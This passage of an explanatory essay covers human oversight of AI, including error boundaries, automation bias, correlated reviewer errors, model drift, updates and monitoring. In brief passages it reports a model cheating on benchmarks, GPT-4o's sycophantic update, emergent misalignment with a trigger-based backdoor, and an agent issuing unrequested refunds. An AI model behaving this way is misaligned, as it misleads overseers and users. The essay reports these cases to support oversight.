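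A page in the manual and an entry in the log would have made MCAS more predictable without changing any code. That remedy is harder to apply to the CT tool because it has no written rule to copy into a manual. The radiologist has to learn from experience, or from someone else's tests, where the tool goes wrong.

### How people learn where a system fails

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) defines a mental model as a simplified representation that a person uses to process new information and make predictions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied people's mental models of a system's error boundary, a function f that is true for the inputs the system handles correctly and false for those it gets wrong. The person's mental model is a second function, m, which is true for the inputs on which she trusts the system. She accepts an error when m is true and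 f is false, and rejects a correct answer when m is false and f is true.

The two functions may even use different information. A doctor may know that a patient doesn't take his tablets, while the system has only his test results. If the system fails on patients like him for a reason that appears only in a measurement the doctor doesn't see, its errors will look random to her.

Bansal and colleagues tested how people learn an error boundary with a game about an assembly line. An AI called Marvin said whether each object was defective. The players, whom the researchers hired online, had no way of judging the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that computed the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin's chance of being right, p, was above 80%, because

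4p − 16(1 − p) > 0 only when p > 0.8

For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. She first learned to distrust small red circles. She then made several mistakes with small blue circles, and after another mistake with a red one she realised that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds, although the rule had only two parts and she learned the result of each decision immediately.

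Players scored higher when a single rule such as "red and square" described Marvin's errors than when there were two alternative rules. They did worse as the number of visible features grew and when the errors were partly random. When Marvin erred on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on others, players still improved with practice. When it also erred on 15% of the other objects, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half. The payoffs may explain part of this, since accepting Marvin's answer on those other objects earned only 1 cent on average, which gave even players who knew the rule little reason to trust it.

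Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider the shape of the error boundary as well as accuracy, and sometimes accept a slightly less accurate model whose errors are easier to learn. For example, if the first CT tool made 250 errors instead of 200, all of them on scans taken after surgery, a radiologist who knew this would still prefer it to the second.

The researchers designed Marvin's errors to follow a simple rule, and developers have no reason to expect such a rule from ordinary training. The study had 25 players in each condition, and the analysis excluded the lowest-scoring quarter. A radiologist may not learn whether the tool was wrong until days later, if at all. If the vendor updates the tool, what she has learned may no longer apply.

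### Hard tasks done well, easy ones badly

People usually expect someone who can solve a hard problem to manage an easier one in the same subject. Three studies from 2023 and 2024 showed that this expectation could mislead people about language models.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 758 management consultants did realistic work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also chose a business problem that looked comparable but that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants without the model solved it, and those with the model were 19 percentage points less likely to. The consultants could not easily tell from the look of a task whether the model would help.

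Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, examined how people form such expectations. Their respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their estimate, but people did generalise between related subjects. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry made them doubt the model on metabolism. Software could predict these patterns fairly well from the text of the questions.

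The models didn't follow the same patterns. Llama-2 70B solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. In one puzzle it kept track of football players who swapped positions, but it lost track of them in another puzzle with almost identical wording.

A more capable model can give worse results if users misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries out the first may sensibly give it only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. The user may conclude that the second can do all mathematics and give it equal numbers of questions from the three subjects, and it gets a third of them wrong.

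Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 came first for users who would rely on a model when they were at least 50% sure of it, and last for users who needed to be 99% sure. The second result is fragile because the scores were close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model, on a scale from 0 to 1) and because the researchers estimated people's beliefs with BERT, a small language model they had trained on the survey.

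*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) compared older and newer models from three families. The larger, more heavily tuned models answered more questions correctly, and questions that people found easy were usually easier for the models too. But the models still made some errors on easy questions, and the study found no range of these questions that an overseer could safely leave unchecked. Older models often avoided answering, whereas newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer, and people who checked the answers frequently overlooked the errors.

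Those models are all old now, and their successors presumably no longer have many of the same gaps. Two papers argue that the general problem remains. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the imperfections of generative AI as local and opaque, and says that a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn success into failure. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) says that people's intuitions about how AI generalises from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". Neither statement is a measurement, but the tests by Roth and colleagues provide more direct evidence about 2026 models. GLM-5.2 cheated more on some benchmarks than on others, so someone who had watched it on only one would have formed the wrong expectation about the next.

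People also still have trouble predicting how machines will perform. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which people could predict how another person would do on one task from how they did on another, but predicted poorly when the performer was a language model. People also judge AI by what humans find easy in tasks that don't involve language. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI that had to spot anyone near a railway track. They took off about 30 points when it missed someone who was barely visible, and about 12 more when the person was easy for a human to see.

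Uneven performance may matter less than whether people can learn its pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference to the bids.

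Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more. They suggest that people may accept a system unlike themselves if they can see clearly where it fails. People aren't confused by a calculator, for example, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't do anything else. Both kinds of failure in this experiment were clearly divided by difficulty, so both were fairly easy to notice. This fits Bansal and colleagues' findings on simple error boundaries. The experiment couldn't show how people react to failures with no visible pattern.

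The bids also suggest that people adjust too little. If the tool's success rate stayed the same, each use would be worth 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 cents after five failures in ten. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, and some may have doubted that they could.

### Forecasting the total but not the case

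Developers can forecast some kinds of average performance well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes predicting some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. A hospital can make similar forecasts from its own records. If the CT tool errs on 2% of scans and the errors are independent, 95% of batches of 10,000 scans will contain between about 172 and 228 errors. The hospital can use this range to plan staffing or to notice that the tool has got worse.

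The radiologist still can't tell from that figure which scans to reread, so she must read them all closely or find another way to choose.

An overseer can also misjudge how often a system will err by applying its average accuracy to the wrong unit. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) gives the example of an inspection system that is 95% accurate on each image. If a large item needs 30 images and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%, not the 5% an inspector might expect from the accuracy per image. In practice, errors may cluster on the same items, which would lower the 78.5% figure.

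Stadelmann and colleagues also explain why some errors look senseless. They quote a riddle that describes a surgeon "who is the boy's father" saying he can't operate on his son, then asks who the surgeon is. A reasoning model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. That is the right answer to an older riddle, which appears on the web in many versions, so the wrong answer was statistically plausible. An overseer who knew how the model had learned might have foreseen trouble with altered riddles. Anyone who read the question could recognise this error, but dangerous errors are usually harder to notice.

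### When the suggestion is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

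| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These percentages give a rough estimate of d, the share of errors an overseer notices. They probably understate it, since a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion and then chose another wrong category also counted as mistaken. The study compared these results with accuracy when the suggestion was correct. Correct suggestions may themselves have raised accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often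 than a hospital would tolerate, and reviewers would have less reason to stay alert with a tool that errs on 2% of cases.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. They measured the effect size with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation so that experiments with different scoring can be compared.

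| Comparison | Effect size (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Tasks that create content | +0.19 |
| Cases where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Cases where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant. Oversight mostly resembles the decision tasks, where the combination did worst.

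Reviewers also add errors by overriding correct answers. If w is the share of correct answers that a reviewer wrongly overrides, and e is again the system's error rate, she removes more errors than she adds only if

w < e × d / (1 − e)

If d is 0.4 and the system errs 10% of the time, she can override up to 4.4% of its correct answers before she lowers overall accuracy. If the system errs 1% of the time, she can override only 0.4%. This margin shrinks as the system improves, which may partly explain why combinations did badly when the AI was better than the people. However, the effect sizes measure average performance, and oversight aims to reduce harm, so a reviewer who stops one fatal dose has done her job even if she also spoils ten trivial answers and lowers the average.

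Larger and more recent studies in breast screening are encouraging. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which AI determined how many radiologists would read it and marked suspicious areas. AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms.

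Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women in the German screening programme. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and recalled no more women for further tests. If a radiologist had marked a mammogram as normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted her to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists chose when to use the software, which may explain some of the difference in detection rates.

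These studies show that AI can help radiologists perform better. Neither study included a group in which the AI decided alone, so they can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. With the German alerts, the AI was in effect checking the radiologist.

People who oversee AI seem to want to know where it is weak. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using their understanding of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to look for wrongly awarded points, or about concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops recorded participants' opinions of these strategies, but not how many errors each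 one caught.

### The independence error

Planners often estimate how many errors will get past review by multiplying two failure rates. If the machine errs on 2% of cases and reviewers miss 20% of errors, the estimate is that errors remain in 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of cases. This is correct only if the 20% applies to this machine's errors. If it comes from a test with other errors, or from the reviewers' own work, it may be far too low. If reviewers in fact miss 60% of this machine's errors, then errors remain in 0.02 × 0.6 = 1.2% of cases, which is 120 in every 10,000 instead of 40.

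Two things can raise the 20% to 60%. The machine may fail on cases that are also hard for people, such as faint bleeds, and its output may persuade the reviewer, as the mammogram suggestions did. Training a system to win people's approval could have the same effect, by favouring errors that people don't notice.

The dependence needn't look large in the statistics. Let p be the machine's error rate and q the rate at which the person, judging every case alone, would be wrong. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

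pq + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If p is 0.02 and q is 0.2, a correlation of only 0.14 raises the result from 0.4% to 1.2%. This triples the number of errors left, though an analyst might dismiss a correlation of that size as weak.

### Judging first and planting errors

A reviewer who records her judgement before seeing the machine's can't have copied it from the machine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an organisation that chooses an interface by user satisfaction may discard the most effective one.

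Having reviewers judge a case before they see the machine's output removes its influence on that judgement but doesn't make hard cases easier. In the example above, suppose the reviewers miss 60% of the machine's errors when they see its output, and would miss 35% if they judged alone. Judging first would then cut the remaining errors from 120 to 70, whereas only 40 would remain if the reviewers' errors were independent of the machine's. Judging first also takes as much time as doing the work without the machine. A hospital could limit the extra time by hiding the tool's output on a random tenth of scans, which would at least show how much the output influences its radiologists. Over the years, the radiologists may also lose the skill to judge alone.

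Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organisation plants among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security software does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Seeding gives a direct estimate of d. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, d is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may help reviewers stay alert. The organisation must remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors affect a patient or a customer.

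The estimate holds only if the planted errors resemble the machine's own. A developer who invents mistakes will tend to think of recognisable ones, and may measure 80% when the true figure is 40%. Reusing the machine's past errors is better, but it leaves out the errors nobody noticed. To find those, the hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on the reviewer, such as a later scan or the patient's outcome.

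### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations may not help a reviewer recognise an AI's errors. In a later experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *Beyond Accuracy* had already suggested that explanations may fail because they can describe how a system works without showing when it goes wrong, and because reading one may take as long as solving the problem from scratch.

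An explanation works better if it gives the reviewer something she can check quickly. When the CT tool highlights the region it has marked as a bleed, the radiologist can look there and reject a false alarm. If the tool misses a bleed, it highlights nothing, so this kind of explanation doesn't help with the more dangerous error. Bansal and colleagues proposed explaining the error boundary. For example, the radiologist could read beside the scan that the tool has often missed bleeds in patients who recently had surgery. Someone has to find that pattern first, and it has to be simple enough to state in a sentence.

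A confidence display can help the radiologist choose which scans to read closely. Suppose 150 of the CT tool's 200 errors fall among the 1,000 scans on which it is least confident. The radiologist examines those closely and catches 90% of their errors, then skims the other 9,000 and catches 20%. She catches 145 errors, or 73%, while reading only a tenth of the scans with care. If a new scanner makes the tool report high confidence on more of its errors, so that only 50 fall among the low-confidence scans, she catches 75, or 38%, with the same routine. She won't notice the change from the displays because they look the same as before.

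The reviewer's confidence is no more reliable as a guide. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. An organisation that seeks a second opinion only when the first reviewer feels unsure could miss many of the cases in which the AI has misled that reviewer.

### A second model as reviewer

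Because people are slow and easily influenced, many developers have a second model check the first. If three independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors, all three will miss 0.8% of them (0.2³). Halving each reviewer's miss rate to 10% reduces the combined rate eightfold, to 0.1%.

When reviewers become more accurate, their shared failures fall much less than they would if their errors were independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often all three members of a team were wrong, both for language models playing the cooperative card game Hanabi and for people. With independent errors, joint failures would have been 2.7 to 46 times rarer in the most accurate teams than in the least accurate, depending on the data. They were only 1.6 to 3.8 times rarer. Reviewers who improve seem to fix the errors that a colleague would have caught anyway, leaving errors concentrated in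 the cases that everyone gets wrong.

Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when the models had different designs and came from different companies. So agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence that their answer is right than their separate accuracies suggest.

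Correlation also varies with the task. In another test in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, copies of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had an error correlation of 0.01. The researchers also tried to break up shared errors by giving half of each team's copies swapped labels. Those teams still did worse in all 12 comparisons than they would have if their errors were independent, though the difference was significant in only three.

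A developer should therefore judge a second model by the share of the first model's actual errors that it catches, not by its overall accuracy. If the second model misses 60% of them and the radiologist reads only the scans on which the two disagree, she never sees 120 of the 200 errors. She also needs to read some of the scans on which they agree. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about six errors, compared with two if the models missed errors independently, and she would have to read it without seeing either model's conclusion.

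## Stability of the approved system over time

The hospital's approval of the CT tool and the radiologist's knowledge of its weak spots apply only while the tool stays the same. A system can change in five ways after approval. Three of these can happen even when the model's parameters are frozen, as vendors often assure customers they are.

| What happens after approval | Are the parameters frozen? | What changes |
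|---|---|---|
| The world drifts | Yes | The cases the system receives, or the right answers to them |
| The supplier updates the system | Only between updates | The parameters, or the software around them |
| The model keeps training in use | No | The parameters, a little at a time |
| An agent gains memory, context or tools | Yes | The other things that determine its actions |
| The system's outputs affect its later data | Yes | The people or process it makes predictions about |

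### Ageing without any change in the software

After a model is frozen, the conditions in which it is used can change in two ways. The inputs may change, for instance if a hospital starts to treat older patients, which statisticians call covariate shift. The right answer for a given input may also change, which they call concept drift. In 2016 an international group of specialists redefined sepsis, so a patient with certain measurements could have the condition under the old definition but not under the new one. A model trained on the old definition would then be wrong about that patient, although neither the patient nor the model had changed. Changes in record-keeping can matter too, and some clinical prediction models became less accurate around the time hospitals replaced ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10.

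In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) use the term "aging" for a model's loss of quality over the time since it was last trained. They trained four standard kinds of model on past data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. Quality declined with time in 91% of the combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In some cases the typical error hardly changed but the largest errors grew, which an overseer who watches only the average would miss. Different models trained on the same data also aged differently, so knowing how the data have drifted isn't enough to predict how a model will age.

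The 91% figure measures how common ageing was, but not how serious it was. The models were fairly simple and predicted numbers, so the figure may not apply to image classifiers or language models.

### Updates from the supplier

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Their first draft reported that the model's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, so the test showed a change in the model's default answer, not a loss of mathematical ability. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with composite numbers included, accuracy fell from 84% in March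 to 51% in June, about what guessing would achieve.

The study also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing had dropped from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% of its programs ran, so by that measure it had improved.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt. The distinction matters for judging whether models are getting worse, but it does little to reassure an overseer. A company that fed GPT-4's code straight into another program would have seen most of that code fail in June, regardless of the model's underlying ability.

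A supplier can also release an update whose faults its own checks don't catch. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

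OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version anyway and later called that the wrong decision. The trial was a particularly weak check because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users were pleased. OpenAI said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future releases and would announce even subtle updates.

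The software around a model can change its answers too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025, although the models had not changed. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for longer documents. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work among servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another fault sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users' complaints were also hard to interpret because the faults affected different servers at different rates.

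Customers can avoid some updates by requesting a dated version of a model. This would not have protected them from Anthropic's server faults, and suppliers eventually retire old versions. Anthropic promises in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. With only 60 days' notice, a hospital that needs six months to approve a new model would have to start before the notice arrived.

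### Narrow training with broad effects

The effects of updating a model's parameters are hard to predict. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou compares fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, to introducing mutations through gene editing.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an extreme case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. When asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a security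 class, so the cause seems to be the deception implied by the examples and not the faulty code alone.

The team also trained a version that misbehaved only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Someone who tested that model without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

Later work found the effect in other settings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) produced it by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice, including models with as few as half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that they associated with a "toxic persona". They could largely reverse it by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

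These experiments used deliberately bad data, which a hospital or bank wouldn't choose. There is weaker evidence that harmless data can also do some damage. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction-following examples made them somewhat more willing to comply with harmful requests. So a customer who fine-tunes a chatbot to answer questions about mortgages can't assume that its behaviour on other subjects is unchanged. The damage may be easy to repair, but somebody first has to find it by testing the chatbot on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

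### More accurate and harder to oversee

An update can make oversight worse even when it makes a system more accurate. Bansal and colleagues showed this in another 2019 paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, using the assembly-line game in which players learn when to trust an AI called Marvin. Partway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players' scores fell when the new version made mistakes on objects that the old one had judged correctly, because players kept trusting Marvin on those objects.

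They measure the compatibility of an update as

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Suppose the CT tool misreads 200 of 10,000 scans, all of them taken after surgery. The radiologist knows this and catches 90% of the errors, so 20 remain. The vendor's update cuts the errors to 150, with 50 on scans taken after surgery and 100 on ordinary scans. She still catches 90% of the errors on scans taken after surgery, but only 20% of those on ordinary scans, where she doesn't expect them. The tool now makes 25% fewer errors, but 85 remain uncorrected, more than four times as many as before.

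The new version correctly reads 9,700 of the 9,800 scans that the old version read correctly, so the compatibility score, C, is about 99%. That score would not have alarmed anyone, even though the new version misreads 100 scans that the old one got right. A vendor should therefore report the number and type of new errors as well as the score.

Bansal and colleagues found that retraining a model on more data, the most ordinary kind of update, could introduce many new errors even as accuracy rose. They proposed adding a penalty to the loss function whenever the new model gets a case wrong that the old one got right. A larger penalty preserves more of what users have learned about the model but may reduce accuracy.

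### Memory, context and tools

An AI agent's next action depends on its parameters and on everything in its current input: instructions, earlier conversation, stored notes and tool results. Any of these inputs can change its behaviour even when its parameters do not change.

Spreading a task over several turns of conversation can by itself make a model perform much worse. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete prompt or in pieces over several turns. Average performance was 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces. The models tended to make assumptions early and then rely on them. Someone who approved such a model after testing it on complete prompts would not have tested it the way most people use a chatbot.

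Stored memories last longer than a conversation. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong et al., 2025) found that when an agent retrieves a record of a similar task, it tends to produce a similar output. If the earlier output was wrong, the agent repeats the error and may then store it as another example. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao et al., 2025) illustrates a related risk with a customer service agent whose memory records that refunds led to good ratings. The agent starts to give refunds that customers haven't asked for, even though every record in its memory may be accurate.

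OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of a user had, in some cases, worsened the sycophancy that came with the GPT-4o update, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Testers using accounts with no stored memories would have missed those cases.

Researchers know less about how agents change over months, and whether long-running agents stabilise or keep degrading is still an open question. Rath (2026), cited by Nicholson, defines agent drift as the progressive degradation of an agent's behaviour and proposes resetting the agent's memory periodically. A reset brings the agent closer to the state people tested, but it also deletes the useful things the agent has learned about its users.

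New tools change what the agent can do. If a company approved an agent to read invoices and an employee later connects it to the bank account, the earlier tests provide no evidence about how it handles payments. It seems sensible to count memory, instructions and tools as part of the approved version, save copies of all three, and require fresh approval for any tool that lets the agent act on something new.

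Conventional software has a similar weakness. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The program that read the file was already installed on those computers and had worked until then.

### Learning in use

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays static in the operating environment, from learning AI, which keeps training in use. The designer can test each version of a learned AI before anyone uses it. This isn't possible with learning AI because it changes continuously, so any assurance must cover the learning process itself.

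Learning can go wrong even when each step looks reasonable. A tool that reads CT scans might train every night on the day's scans. After a month with few children among the patients, it could get better at reading adults' scans and worse at reading children's, because neural networks tend to lose skills that recent data don't exercise. Users may also feed a system bad examples on purpose. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch because people had taught it to post abuse. The overseer's corrections also become training data, so the system may learn from being interrupted.

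Engineers faced this problem long before modern machine learning. In 1967 an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. The controller had begun to oscillate and didn't reduce its settings enough to stop oscillating. Spam filters, however, have learned from users' reports for decades without much need for approval. Their mistakes usually do little harm, and people can see and correct many of them.

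A developer can keep some of the benefit of learning in use by training a copy of the approved system. The approved version stays in service while the copy learns from new cases, and the copy replaces it only after passing a fixed set of tests. The system then changes through a series of updates, which have the same problems as other updates.

### Predictions that change their own data

A prediction can alter what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this a formal treatment in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that appear once people act on that model's predictions. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on case z, its average loss in use is

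PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

An ordinary test draws z from older data, collected while people were using another model or none, so it can give the wrong answer even if the testers do everything else correctly. Retraining on the latest data may not solve the problem, because each new model changes the data again:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ(now))

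This process settles if the model affects the data weakly enough. For example, an app might predict how many minutes it will take to drive along a road. If it predicts a long journey, drivers avoid the road and the journey gets shorter. Suppose the actual time is 60 − 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted time. A prediction of 50 minutes leads to an actual time of 35. The app then predicts 35, and the journey takes 42.5. Over further rounds, the predicted and actual times converge to 40. If drivers respond more strongly, so that the actual time is 88 − 1.2θ, 40 minutes is still the only prediction that matches the actual time. But starting from a prediction of 50, the actual times are 28, then 54.4, then about 23, and the swings keep growing.

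Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that result from deploying it. Another model may still be better to deploy, because it might lead to data that are easier to predict or, more importantly, to better outcomes for people.

A medical model can appear less accurate when doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a sepsis model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 400 would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond to the flags and prevent half of those cases. The records now show that only 200 of the 1,000 developed sepsis, so the share of correct alerts seems to have fallen from 40% to 20%. A hospital might switch off the model even though it was helping to save lives. If the hospital instead retrained the model on those records, the model would learn to underestimate such patients' risk without treatment.

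Vaid and colleagues (2023) used records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions to simulate how acting on a model's predictions affects its later retraining. They assumed that doctors responded to predictions of death and sometimes prevented the deaths, then retrained the model on the altered records. After one round of retraining, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, had fallen by between 9% and 39%. The size of the drop in the simulation depends on how often doctors are assumed to act and succeed. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording which patients were treated because of an alert, although it still can't observe what would have happened to them without that treatment.

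As AI-generated text makes up more of the public internet, developers may train new language models on the output of older ones. Tech Brew's *Why AI models might degrade over time* (2025) describes the risk of model collapse, in which indiscriminate training on such text causes irreversible defects. Florian Douetteau, who runs the AI company Dataiku, told Tech Brew that developers could probably avoid collapse for now if they kept selecting high-quality data.

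### How many checked cases it takes

Suppose the CT tool read 95% of scans correctly when the hospital approved it, and the hospital wants to notice if accuracy falls to 92%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. With p₀ as the old accuracy and p₁ as the new one, the number of scans it needs is about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

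The two constants are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is 0.359 + 0.228 = 0.587. Dividing it by 0.03 and squaring the result gives about 380 scans. In 380 scans, the hospital would expect 19 errors at the old accuracy and about 30 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at roughly 26.

The number of scans needed depends heavily on the size of the fall. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 150 scans, while detecting a fall to 94% takes about 3,100. The formula also assumes that the hospital knows the original 95% exactly. If that figure came from a test the same size as the new one, each test would need about 830 scans.

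For each of these scans, someone has to establish the right answer without relying on the tool. If the hospital handles 200 scans a week and can check 20, checking 380 takes 19 weeks. In that time the tool would make about 114 more errors than at 95% accuracy. Testing for a decline more often doesn't make the evidence accumulate faster. A hospital that ran a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Factories have dealt with this since the 1950s with control charts that add up small deviations and raise an alarm only when the total crosses a limit.

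Monitoring the inputs is quicker than monitoring accuracy because it doesn't require the correct answer for each scan. The hospital can compare patients' ages, scanner models or the share of scans the tool flags with last year's figures. But a change in inputs doesn't always reduce accuracy, and this monitoring can miss concept drift, which can make the tool less accurate even when the inputs stay the same. Kore and colleagues (2024) tested drift detectors on chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that monitoring a model's performance was a poor way to notice that the images had changed, and that detection depended strongly on the number of images and the type of patient. The hospital therefore needs to monitor both inputs and accuracy.

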